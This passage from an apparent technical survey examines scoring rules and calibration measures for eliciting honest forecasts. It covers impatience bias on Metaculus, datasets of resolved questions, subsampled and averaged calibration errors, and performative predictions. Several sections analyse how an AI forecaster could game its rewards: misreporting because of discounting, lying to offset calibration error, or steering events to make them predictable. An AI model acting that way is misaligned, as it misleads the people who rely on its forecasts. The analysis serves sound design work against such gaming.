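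Chambers and Lambert show how to tell such forecasters apart with the example of a person about to take a pass-or-fail test, who thinks the chance of passing is one half. Before the test, the person can choose either 6 dollars for sure or the right to pick one of two bets afterwards, one paying 10 dollars for a pass and the other 10 dollars for a fail. Someone who expects to learn nothing from the test values the later choice at 5 dollars and so takes the 6. Someone who expects to know the result after taking the test values it at 10 dollars and waits. If the person has some chance of learning the result and otherwise expects to learn nothing, waiting is better when that chance is above 20 per cent.

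One choice reveals only which side of 20 per cent the person is on. The experimenter could learn more by offering many choices with different amounts. Chambers and Lambert instead ask for the forecaster's whole distribution of possible later beliefs, draw one choice at random, and make it on the forecaster's behalf. In a simple version, the experimenter draws two numbers, A and B, between 0 and 1. The forecaster gets either A for sure, or a later choice between B for sure and a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.

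Suppose a forecaster believes 0.5 now and expects to believe either 0.9 or 0.1 later, with even odds. If B is 0.3, it will take the bet in the first case and the 0.3 in the second, so the later choice is worth 0.6. If A is 0.55, an honest report gets it the later choice. If it falsely claimed to expect no news, the experimenter would value the later choice at only 0.5 and give it the 0.55 instead, a loss of 0.05. Because the forecaster doesn't know which numbers will come up, any false distribution risks a worse choice. But the average loss can be small. For this lie, it is only about 0.005 over all values of A and B, when the largest payment is 1.

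With more dates, the experimenter draws a *menu* at random. In the election example, an August menu would contain several September menus, each containing several October menus of bets on the result. The forecaster reports its beliefs at each date, and the experimenter uses them to pick the best item from the current menu. The experimenter keeps the menu secret until the last report. Chambers and Lambert prove that this makes honesty strictly best at every date if the draw can come arbitrarily close to any finite menu. A simpler extension of the two-number version fails with two intermediate dates, because different sets of expectations can lead to the same choices in every draw.

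The practical difficulty is the size of the reports. If the model allows for ten possible beliefs in September, and ten possible October beliefs after each of them, its August report contains a hundred branches. With twelve weekly updates, it would contain a trillion. Designers can ask for a few ranges or a standard curve instead. If all the signals and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution, as might suit a forecast of company earnings, one variance and one estimate per date are enough. The basic versions assume that the forecaster is indifferent to risk and doesn't discount later payments.

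These payments don't help with questions that take a long time to resolve either, because most of the payments depend on the outcome. In the simple version, the experimenter can pay some of the money early, but those amounts depend only on what the forecaster says, so a myopic model would report whatever made the first payment largest. The method therefore suits forecasters that plan ahead, and recursive forecasting suits myopic ones. A developer who doesn't know which kind of model they have can't safely rely on either method.

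If a developer wants only honest probabilities from a forward-looking model, summing the scores is enough, and the developer may not need to ask more than once. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study a forecaster who has to work to find a piece of evidence and could secretly stop looking. A single report at the end gives as much incentive to keep looking as continual reports do if finding nothing is uninformative, if the evidence settles the question, or if it can point in only one direction. In other cases, collecting reports along the way and lowering the reward over time can sometimes get the forecaster to work more.

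### Letting a later forecaster stand in for the outcome

Some questions never resolve clearly, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that can pay forecasters without knowing the outcome. It could also pay them this week for forecasts about 2030.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report once. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else receives the improvement in log score that their forecast brought, with the final forecast f in place of the outcome. Someone who moved the figure from p′ to p receives

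f log₂(p/p′) + (1 − f) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

A forecaster can earn more under this rule in two ways, by predicting the final forecast well and by pushing it towards certainty, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. Suppose the market opens at 50 per cent and Alice gets a hint that is right 60 per cent of the time, so she believes the probability is 60 per cent. Other people sometimes get hints that are right 90 per cent of the time, so she could pretend to have one by reporting 90 per cent. Each later forecaster believes her report and gets an independent hint that is right 80 per cent of the time.

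| Later hints before the market closes | Alice's expected pay for reporting 0.60 (bits) | Alice's expected pay for reporting 0.90 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.371 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.029 | −0.075 |

With one later hint, lying pays almost thirteen times as much as honesty. With four, the independent evidence mostly outweighs her false report, and honesty pays more. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that enough later hints make honesty strictly best for everyone who is scored, provided the others are honest. Forecasters too close to the end get the flat fee instead. If the sponsor wants four forecasters after each one it scores, and wants to score about 20 on average, the market should close with probability 1/24 after each report. Each forecaster then has a 16 per cent chance of getting the flat fee.

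Hiding Alice's report from the final forecaster wouldn't fix the problem by itself. She could no longer mislead anyone, but she would gain by moving her report towards what someone without her information would believe. The final forecaster would still need plenty of independent evidence.

The proof assumes that all forecasters start from the same known prior, that their signals are independent given the outcome, and that each signal carries a minimum amount of information. A single model that forecasts every month breaks the rule that each forecaster reports only once, and it may see only one month's news before its next report becomes the target. Separate models fit these conditions better, but if they learned from much of the same text, ten of them may provide far fewer than ten independent signals.

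Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Forecasters could all repeat the opening forecast, though they would earn nothing, which is less than they would earn by being honest. They could also all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider these outcomes less plausible, and describe testing the market in practice as the most important next step. With copies of one model, a shared mistake is probably a greater danger than a deliberate swap. If every copy overestimates the same risk, their forecasts will agree and earn good scores, and no outcome will reveal the error.

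## When the date of the reward depends on the outcome

Scoring a forecast against the real outcome means waiting for it, and on many questions how long depends on the answer. Suppose someone asks in January whether a volcano will erupt before the end of the year. If it erupts in March, the forecast can be scored then, but if it never erupts, the forecast can't be scored until the end of December. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards cares more about its score if the volcano erupts early, so it has a reason to overstate the chance of an eruption.

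Hoga and Lehmann call such events *time-varying*, in contrast to *time-fixed* events, such as an election or next quarter's growth figure, whose outcome becomes known on a scheduled date. Impatience doesn't distort forecasts of time-fixed events, because the payment date is fixed.

### How impatience shifts the best report

Hoga and Lehmann use the example of forecasting whether a player who has won the first game of a best-of-three series will win the series. The question can resolve "yes" after game two, but it can't resolve "no" until after game three.

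Let p be the forecaster's belief that the player will win and e the probability of a win in game two. An early reward is worth 1 + r times as much to the forecaster as the same reward a game later. If the forecaster reports G, its expected Brier penalty, weighted for impatience, is

e(1 + r)(1 − G)² + (p − e)(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G².

The first two terms add up to (p + er)(1 − G)². Setting the derivative to zero then gives

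G = (p + er)/(1 + er).

With p = 0.5, e = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the best report is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. If e or r is zero, the best report is the belief.

The formula counts each early win as 1 + r wins and then computes the share of wins. The forecaster in effect reports honestly on a distorted probability, so every strictly proper rule gives the same G. Multiplying the score by ten doesn't help either, because it scales early and late rewards equally.

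The bias reverses if only a "no" can come early. If the question had been whether the opponent would win, the best report would be p/(1 + er), where e is now the probability of an early "no", or about 0.455 with the same numbers. Some questions can resolve early either way. For example, a candidate to succeed a chief executive might get the job early, or might die or lose out to someone else. If we extend the formula to this case, the forecaster overstates the probability when the share of early resolutions that are "yes" is higher than p, and understates it when that share is lower.

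Impatience also distorts forecasts of when something will happen. In these forecasts, the forecaster gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. The continuous ranked probability score, a standard rule, adds up the Brier penalties over all those dates, and the scorer can calculate it as soon as the event occurs. Hoga and Lehmann prove that the forecaster does best by multiplying the probability that the event happens on each date by the weight they put on a reward at that date, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose an event is certain to happen within ten years and is equally likely at any moment. A forecaster with a continuous discount rate of 10 per cent a year would report a 62 per cent chance that it happens in the first five years, instead of 50. An infinitely impatient forecaster would put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

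### The same bias without impatience

A scoring system can put extra weight on early outcomes even if the forecaster is perfectly patient. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes platforms that average a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole average if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The early forecasts therefore count 26 times as much when the answer is "yes", so r is 25. The formula gives a best report of 0.74 for a belief of 0.10.

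The solution is to fix the weight of each day in advance. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the forecasting platform does this by scoring every day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero. Without this rule, someone forecasting whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 could gain by starting near 100 per cent and lowering their forecast later. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, still describes averaging scores over the days with an active forecast. It also says that questions about events "before" a date generally close as soon as the event happens.

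Metaculus' rule removes the bias that averaging causes, but forecasters still get their points sooner if the event happens early, so impatience can still affect what they report.

### What forecasters on Metaculus did

At least one forecaster has described this motive. A user in the top 1 per cent on the platform CSET-Foretell commented on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook over antitrust before January 2025. The user wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" was likely to be years away, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

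To find out whether such behaviour is common, Hoga and Lehmann studied yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, which awards points soon after its moderators settle an outcome. They classified 2,005 questions by hand: 775 were time-fixed, 798 could resolve early only as "yes", 197 could resolve early only as "no", and 235 were ambiguous. The main analysis compares the first two groups, using about 215,000 forecasts by 202 people who had each made at least 80 forecasts on at least 40 different events in each group.

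Nobody can observe what these people believed, so the study compares each person's calibration on the two kinds of question. It also reweights the forecasts to balance their topics, because elections accounted for 25 per cent of the time-fixed forecasts but only 3 per cent of the time-varying ones. The table shows the average forecasts implied by the study's fitted lines.

| How often the events happened | Average forecast, time-fixed | Average forecast, time-varying |
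|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% |

Forecasts of time-fixed events were close to the observed frequencies, while forecasts of time-varying events were too high, especially for likely events. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that removing the extra bias would improve the Brier score on time-varying events by at least 3.5 per cent.

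The gap is well established, but its cause is less certain. Balancing the topics barely changed it, and comparing each person with themselves rules out the explanation that different people chose different questions. The gap also remained clear when using only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last. At a frequency of 70 per cent, the fitted gap is about 8 points for first forecasts and 6 for last ones. If impatience were the cause, the gap should be larger for first forecasts, which involve a longer wait, but the study doesn't test whether the difference between the two gaps is more than noise.

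Hoga and Lehmann also argue against a cognitive bias as the explanation, because a bias would be unlikely to reverse when the question does. Forecasts were indeed somewhat too low on the 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no", though that pattern is less clear and most of those questions concern sports and other competitions. The reversal is evidence against a general tendency to say "yes", but not against a tendency to expect sudden change. People who expect too many upsets would overestimate the probability that a president resigns and underestimate the probability that a favourite survives every round of a tournament.

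The size and shape of the effect also suggest that impatience isn't the whole explanation. Raising a forecast from 70 to 79 per cent requires an r of at least 0.6, even if every "yes" would come early. Half of the forecasts were for no more than 118 days ahead, so the forecasters would have to value a point now 1.6 times as much as a point about four months later. The formula also predicts almost no distortion near certainty, yet even the most confident forecasts of time-varying events came true less than 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary overconfidence may account for some of this.

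Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their study underestimates how much a forecaster who fully maximised discounted rewards would misreport, because people also like to be honest and may not notice the incentive. They don't expect the effect to be the same size elsewhere.

### Four possible remedies

For most purposes, Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to turn a time-varying event into a time-fixed one. Instead of asking when China will invade Taiwan, a sponsor can ask whether it will have invaded by 1 January, and pay nothing until then. Several such questions with different dates give a rough forecast of the timing. However, a distant payment date gives an impatient forecaster little reason to make an effort. Informal rewards can also arrive early, because a pundit who predicted a war gains a reputation on the day it starts.

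The sponsor could instead increase later payments to offset the forecaster's discounting, but this requires knowing r. Suppose the sponsor assumes r is 0.5 and pays 1.5 times as much for late resolutions. If the forecaster is patient, the extra payment creates the opposite bias. In the worked example, the best report falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

A sponsor could also correct the forecasts afterwards by running the formula backwards:

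p = G − er(1 − G).

Correcting the report requires knowing both e and r, and e is part of the forecaster's private beliefs. For a report of 0.545, the corrected figure is 0.50 if er is 0.1 and 0.45 if er is 0.2.

The last option is to offer no reward. That removes the reason to misreport, but also the reason to take care. It may also be impossible to remove every reward, since the bias appeared on Metaculus even though most forecasts there earned only points and reputation.

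### Paying interest on long bets

Prediction markets have a related problem, because a bet ties up money until the question resolves. A trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents expects to gain 10 cents whether it pays out tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the money could earn more elsewhere. Traders therefore avoid distant questions. The traders who remain may push prices towards 50 cents. At a price of 20 cents, betting on "yes" ties up 20 cents and betting on "no" ties up 80, so correcting a price that is too low takes less money than correcting one that is too high.

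The two largest prediction markets now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested the idea in simulated markets with language models as traders. Moving the resolution date from four days to two years away biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points an earlier study found in real markets. Paying interest removed about 83 per cent of the loss in accuracy. It also raised the share of their wealth that traders invested from 17 to 62 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when resolution was four days away.

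Paying interest offsets impatience in the same way as increasing the later payments, with the interest rate used in place of the forecaster's r. It therefore helps only to the extent that the interest rate matches r. A trader who could earn more in stocks still prefers the bet that pays sooner. Kalshi and Polymarket also pay interest on a position's current value, not on the original stake, so someone whose 500-dollar position falls to 250 dollars earns interest on only 250. Maresca's experiment varied the time to resolution, not whether one answer would arrive before the other, so it doesn't show how much interest would reduce the bias towards early events.

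A model trained on market prices would presumably learn any such distortion along with the information in the prices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, for example, took prices from Polymarket's 512 highest-volume markets.

### Discounting in an AI system

For an AI forecaster, r could come from the discount factor used in training. Suppose an episode advances in weekly steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and the score arrives when the question resolves. An event might happen in week 4 or just before the deadline in week 52. A score in week 4 then counts 1.62 times as much as one in week 52, so r is 0.62. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.2, training would favour a report of about 0.555.

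This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment has yet shown a language model learning the bias this way. The developer can easily avoid the bias by crediting each score to its forecast without discounting for the wait. Turtel and colleagues give one undiscounted score per forecast, and Ye and colleagues add up the scores from different dates without discounting, so r is zero in both designs. A developer could still bring back the averaging problem by giving every event the same total weight regardless of how long it stayed open.

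A deployed model might have its own preference for early scores. If it values only scores that arrive before its replacement next year, then on a question about whether something will happen before 2030, only a "yes" can be scored in time. This amounts to an infinite r, so the model would report near certainty even for an event it thinks unlikely. Arun's chain of monthly forecasts would avoid this if the developer gave each score on its scheduled date, even when the event had already happened. The Metaculus results make such behaviour plausible in people, but they aren't evidence that any AI system has this preference.

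### Training only on questions that have resolved

Even if a model doesn't discount future rewards, a developer can teach it to overstate the chances of early events by training it only on questions that have already resolved. Suppose that in January 2026 someone writes 1,000 questions, each asking whether a different event will happen before 2030. Each event has a 10 per cent chance of happening by December 2026 and a 40 per cent chance of happening before 2030. A developer who collects the resolved questions that December will find about 100 that resolved "yes" and none that resolved "no". A model trained only on these would learn to answer "yes" every time, and a proper scoring rule would reward it for doing so.

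Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this effect on Metaculus. Of 2,018 resolved questions, only 35 had a scheduled resolution date still in the future. Including them raised the observed frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Hoga and Lehmann left such questions out of their analysis. Including them makes forecasts look too low, which would have hidden part of the overstatement they found.

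Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found the same flaw in datasets built for language models. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset had resolved early, and at least 10 per cent of those in another were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had already resolved. The flaw can also favour "no". One question from 2021 was whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model tested in 2025 could infer that the answer must be "no" from the fact that the question had already resolved.

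These studies show that the selection exists and distorts measured calibration. Neither compares models trained with and without the affected questions, so the size of the effect on a trained model's forecasts is unknown. The direction is easier to predict, because training on a proper score moves a model's forecasts towards the frequencies in its training data.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could already have been confirmed, which in practice means filtering by the scheduled deadline instead of the actual resolution date. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the collection that supplies AlphaBet's training questions, takes resolved Polymarket events whose full lifetimes fall between June 2025 and June 2026. That rule prevents the bias if a lifetime runs to the scheduled deadline. If it ends when the predicted event happens, the collection can still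 include early occurrences without the questions that would have balanced them.

Filtering by deadline also discards most long-range questions. Lehmann suggests asking for a probability for each period instead of one for the whole span. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and nobody can fully score them until 2038. If it had given a probability for each year, researchers could already score the years that have passed, including those without an earthquake.

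## When many forecasts are judged together

A scorer with many forecasts on record, such as one earthquake probability for each year, can grade them together by their calibration error. Calibration error describes a forecaster well but makes a poor reward, because a forecaster can reduce it by giving a forecast it doesn't believe to offset earlier bad luck.

The most common version, the *expected calibration error*, puts all forecasts with the same stated probability v into one group. Its total over all the groups is

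sum over v of | sum of (x − v) within the group |,

where x is the outcome (1 or 0). Dividing by the number of forecasts gives the figure that researchers usually publish. Positive and negative gaps within a group cancel before the bars remove the sign, so what happened on one day affects the best report on another. A sum of Brier scores squares each gap before adding it, so nothing cancels.

### A two-day case

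A forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 on day one, and the event happens. On day two it gives a probability of 0, and the event doesn't happen.

| Report on day two | Total calibration error | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the forecaster honestly says 0, the 0.5 group contains a single event that happened, which leaves an error of 0.5. If it says 0.5 again, that group contains two events, one of which happened, so the measured error is 0. The forecaster can do this just by remembering day one, without anticipating later rounds.

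*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer version. Suppose the first 100 events are fair coin flips, the next 100 are certain not to happen, and the last 100 are certain to happen. The number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 4, so an honest forecaster ends with a total error of about 4. A dishonest forecaster can cancel this error by forecasting 0.5 for some events whose outcomes it already knows. It needs eight such lies on average, which raise its total Brier penalty from 25 to 27.

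A forecaster that looks ahead may start lying before it has had any bad luck. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) discusses a series of fair coin flips followed by an equal number of events that are certain to happen. If the forecaster says 0.5 on the flips, it can use the later events to make up for too few heads but not for too many. So it says 0.625 on every flip, which almost guarantees fewer heads than it forecast. It then repeats 0.625 on the certain events until they make up the shortfall. With 100 flips, this takes about 33 of the certain events. The total calibration error ends up below 0.2, compared with about 4 for honest forecasts, while the total Brier penalty rises from 25 to about 31.

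A forecaster with no memory can also lower its calibration error by ignoring what it knows about each question. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that under the standard measures, replacing every forecast with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. On the news questions that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, a model that always gave the overall frequency of 28.5 per cent would have had a calibration error of zero, lower than any of their trained models had, but its Brier score would have been 0.204, worse than even the untrained model's.

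### What counts as a truthful measure

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, turned this problem into a precise test. They consider a forecaster who knows the true probability of each event, given everything that has happened so far. A measure is (α, β)-truthful if, for every possible joint distribution of the outcomes,

honest forecaster's expected penalty ≤ α × lowest expected penalty of any strategy + β.

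Exact truthfulness means α = 1 and β = 0. A measure that is always zero would meet this condition, so the measure must also be *complete* and *sound*. Roughly, completeness means that the average penalty per forecast shrinks to zero as the series gets longer if the forecasts are right, and soundness means that it stays above zero if they are wrong.

None of the existing measures examined met all three requirements. On some series of T events, the expected calibration error gives a dishonest forecaster a total penalty of zero, while an honest forecaster's penalty grows in proportion to T. This can happen when the true probabilities all differ slightly, because each honest forecast is then in its own group and no errors cancel.

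The *smooth calibration error* avoids that flaw by treating forecasts of 0.70 and 0.71 almost alike. It multiplies each gap by a weight between −1 and 1 that can change only gradually with the stated probability, and uses the weights that make the total largest. But on some series, a dishonest forecaster still gets zero while an honest one's total grows with √T. More generally, whenever the events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's error is of order √T, while some other strategy keeps the error to a power of log T.

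Proper scores are exactly truthful, but they aren't complete. A forecaster who honestly gives a 50% chance of heads on each flip of a fair coin gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 per flip, however long the series.

### Scoring a random half of the record

Haghtalab and colleagues propose the *subsampled smooth calibration error* as a remedy. The scorer tosses a coin for each round to decide whether to keep it, then computes the smooth calibration error of the rounds that remain. The measure is the average of this error over all possible sets of tosses.

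This makes it harder to offset an old error, because the errors in the old and new forecasts cancel only if the scorer keeps both. In the two-day case, the liar's error is zero if both days remain and 0.5 if only one does, which averages 0.25 over the four possibilities. The honest forecaster's error is 0.5 whenever day one remains, which also averages 0.25. The liar no longer gains anything, and a report between 0 and 0.5 does worse than either the lie or the honest forecast.

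But lying still helps in the 300-event series. The eight or so lies that reduced the ordinary error from 4 to zero reduce the subsampled error from about 2.8 to about 2.1.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the measure is complete, sound and (c, 0)-truthful, where the constant c doesn't depend on the length of the series or on how the events are related. This guarantee is about growth rates and is weak for any particular series. Multiplying out the constants in the proof gives a value of c above 100,000. The true value is probably far smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out a lie that halves the penalty. The guarantee also fails if the forecasts can affect the outcomes.

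### Lies that subsampling doesn't stop

Qiao and Zhao wanted a measure that also protects the people who use the forecasts. They started from *U-Calibration*, which measures how much better someone acting on the forecasts could have done by acting on one constant forecast instead. It takes the worst case over all bounded proper scoring rules, which represent the different decisions people face. Qiao and Zhao found two incentives to lie that remain even if the scorer drops rounds at random.

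One incentive to misreport arises because people's decisions can change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a forecaster says 0.499 before each of 100 events that happen and 0.501 before each of 100 that don't. Moving every forecast by 0.001 would make the record perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who bet on the events rated above 0.5 would have lost every bet. Qiao and Zhao construct a series in which honest forecasts follow this pattern. The next true probability is slightly higher after each event that happens and slightly lower after each one that doesn't, so the events that happened all end up below some cut-off and the others above it. Over T events, honest forecasts then receive a penalty proportional to T, while saying 0.5 every time keeps it to about √T. They prove that a gap of this size is unavoidable for any complete measure that protects everyone who acts on the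 forecasts from such losses.

The other incentive is to hedge. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 20 per cent chance and the next 100 each have an 80 per cent chance. If 23 of the first 100 happen, someone who takes precautions whenever the forecast is above 21 per cent will regret not having taken them every time, so the honest forecaster is penalised for bad luck. A forecaster who says 40 and 60 per cent instead almost never is. But those forecasts would lead someone with a 30 per cent threshold to take precautions before all 200 events, which is wasteful for the first 100. U-Calibration doesn't count that waste, because it compares people's results only with what a constant forecast would have achieved. Hedging does raise the average Brier penalty, from 0.16 to 0.20.

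Qiao and Zhao's replacement is *subsampled step calibration*. For each possible cut-off, the scorer adds up the gaps for all forecasts at or below it, then takes the largest total in absolute value. As before, the scorer averages the result over random selections of rounds. When the events are independent, the measure is truthful up to a constant factor.

When the events depend on one another, the guarantee holds only if the true probabilities include some random noise, which breaks up the finely tuned series described above. If the noise has size c, the factor is of order √log(1/c), and the guarantee has an additive term that grows with a power of log(T/c). Without noise, dependent events can still produce the large gap.

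### Exact honesty for a batch

Hartline and colleagues achieved exact truthfulness in a simpler setting, where the forecaster submits all its forecasts before learning any of the outcomes, and the outcomes are independent. Their *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) works as follows:

1. Draw a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. Add up the gaps between forecasts and outcomes in each bin, and square each of the two totals.
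3. Add the squares, divide by T², and average over all cut-offs.

The expected result is

ATB(reports, true probabilities) + (1/T²) × sum of p(1 − p),

where p is the true probability of each event. The first term compares the reports with the true probabilities instead of the outcomes, so it is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is the penalty for luck, and the reports can't change it. The variances of independent events simply add up, so the total is the same however the forecasts are grouped. Ordinary binned measures divide by the size of each bin, which lets a forecaster reduce the penalty for luck by moving forecasts between bins.

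A scorer can also keep a more familiar method by sorting the forecasts, putting equal numbers in each bin and adding the squared totals. Equal bin sizes make this version exactly truthful under the same conditions.

A dishonest report can sometimes do as well as an honest one. If two events have true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, reporting 0.5 for both does equally well. When the questions are a random sample from a larger population, honesty is strictly best for a forecaster that has to choose its method before seeing the sample. But an honest forecaster's advantage over a calibrated one that knows less is only the difference in their Brier scores divided by T, the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, a Brier advantage of 0.04 shrinks to 0.00004. ATB therefore gives a model almost no reward for learning more about each question.

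Both of the theorem's conditions matter. If outcomes arrive between forecasts, the two-day lie works again, giving an ATB of 0, compared with 0.0625 for honest forecasts. If outcomes are related, a forecaster can lower its expected ATB by spreading its forecasts out. Suppose two questions are certain to have the same answer, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Reporting 0.5 for both gives an expected ATB of 0.25, but reporting 0.25 for one and 0.75 for the other lowers it to 0.203.

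### Why a running series allows only near-honesty

Hartline and colleagues left open whether an exactly truthful measure could exist for forecasts made one after another. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no such measure can also be complete and sound, even if the events are independent.

The argument relies on rare runs of bad luck. Suppose ten fair coin flips are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. About one time in a thousand, all ten flips come up tails. An honest forecaster's record then has ten forecasts of 0.5 for events that didn't happen, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.5 for the certain events, its record has twenty forecasts of 0.5, and half of the events happened. A measure that distinguishes good calibration from bad should give this false record a lower penalty. A forecaster that is dishonest only after such a run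 can therefore expect a slightly lower penalty overall than one that is always honest. The full proof also covers measures that depend on the order of the forecasts.

The gain that they prove unavoidable shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer, which leaves room for measures that are very nearly truthful. They construct one from the smooth calibration error per forecast:

(smooth error − T^(−a), or zero if that is negative) + T^(−a) × average Brier penalty.

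The designer chooses a between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting T^(−a) makes an allowance for bad luck, so an honest forecaster rarely has any calibration penalty to cancel. The small Brier term gives every strategy some penalty, which keeps the ratio between the honest penalty and the lowest possible one close to 1. For long enough series, and however the events are related, that ratio is at most

1 + T^a × exp(−T^(1 − 2a)/32).

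With 10,000 forecasts and a = 0.25, the bound is about 1.44, if the series is long enough for the theorem to apply. But the allowance is then 0.1, so any smooth calibration error below that doesn't count. Choosing a = 0.4 lowers the allowance to 0.025 but raises the bound to about 34, which is too weak to be useful. For a test of 965 questions, like Turtel and colleagues', a = 0.25 gives an allowance of 0.18. Even their untrained model's calibration error was smaller than that, so the measure would probably have ranked all their models by Brier score alone.

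### Choosing what to reward

| Measure | When outcomes arrive | Events covered | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of proper scores | At any time | Any | Exact |
| Expected calibration error | At any time | None in general | Large gap |
| Subsampled smooth error | After each forecast | Any joint distribution | Up to a constant factor |
| Subsampled step calibration | After each forecast | Independent, or with noisy probabilities | Up to a constant factor if independent; weaker with noise |
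| ATB | After all the forecasts | Independent | Exact |
| Smooth error with allowance and Brier term | After each forecast | Any joint distribution, in a long series | Up to a factor approaching 1 |

For most designers, the best choice is to reward a model with a sum of proper scores and use calibration error only to describe the model's forecasts. The drawback of proper scores is that they have no fixed value that marks a forecaster as honest. An average Brier penalty of 0.20 could come from an honest forecaster facing hard questions or a biased one facing easier questions, and calibration error helps tell them apart.

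Calibration error is a reliable description of a model's forecasts only while no decision depends on it. If a developer keeps whichever version has the lowest calibration error, or a model expects the developer to do so, calibration becomes a reward again. Hiding past outcomes and forecasts from the model prevents it from offsetting old errors, but the model can still give every question the same answer to lower its calibration error. A developer should therefore publish the calibration error with the model's Brier score and the Brier score that a constant forecast would have received.

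A designer who has to reward calibration itself, perhaps because a customer's contract specifies it, can use ATB for a fixed batch of unrelated questions. The designer also needs a separate reward for informative forecasts, such as a sum of Brier scores, which would not weaken the incentive to be honest. For a running series, Gokul and colleagues' measure has the stronger guarantee if there are enough forecasts to make the allowance small. With a few hundred forecasts, the subsampled smooth error still responds to modest miscalibration, but a model under strong optimisation pressure could learn to lower it by lying.

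## When a forecast changes the events it will be scored on

A published forecast often affects the event it predicts, but the guarantees discussed so far mostly assume that it doesn't. If a trusted forecaster says that a bank run is likely, depositors withdraw their money and a run becomes more likely. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*.

Influence over the event gives a forecaster a second way to raise its score. Let f(r) be the probability that the forecaster expects the event to have once it has published the report r. Its expected Brier reward is then

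−f(r)(1 − f(r)) − (r − f(r))².

The first term now depends on the report too, and it improves as the event becomes more predictable.

Suppose a start-up is looking for investors, and a favourable forecast attracts some, so that f(r) = 0.6 + 0.25r.

| Report | Resulting probability | Penalty for uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
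| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.149 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.150 |

Only a report of 0.80 matches the probability it brings about, but 0.95 gets the best score.

Later rounds can add to the distortion. If the start-up's success would also make the next question easier, cutting the forecaster's expected penalty on it by 0.2, the best report rises to 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable for this reason. Rubi and Johannes add that a forecaster could use later forecasts to help earlier ones come true. After giving the start-up a 95 per cent chance of success in March, it could publish optimistic forecasts about the start-up's market in April.

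### Honesty as a fixed point

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast r honest if it equals f(r), what the forecaster believes after publishing r. Such a forecast is a *fixed point* of f. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, but there may be several.

Their bank-run example has three:

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

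A forecaster could honestly report a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 for a bank run. Under the Brier score, though, it does best by reporting 1, which makes the probability of a run 0.946. Its expected penalty is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for honestly reporting 0.1, which would leave the bank fairly safe.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response function has that probability as its only fixed point, yet a different report scores better. If the event's probability always matched the forecast, a strictly proper rule would score any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 worse than some other forecast. The response function can then be changed slightly so that only the original forecast still matches the event's probability. If the change is small enough,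 the other forecast still scores better.

Nor are such cases rare. If nature draws a smooth response function at random, then under mild conditions the chance that an honest report between 0 and 1 scores best is zero. For the Brier score, the reason is visible in the condition for the best report:

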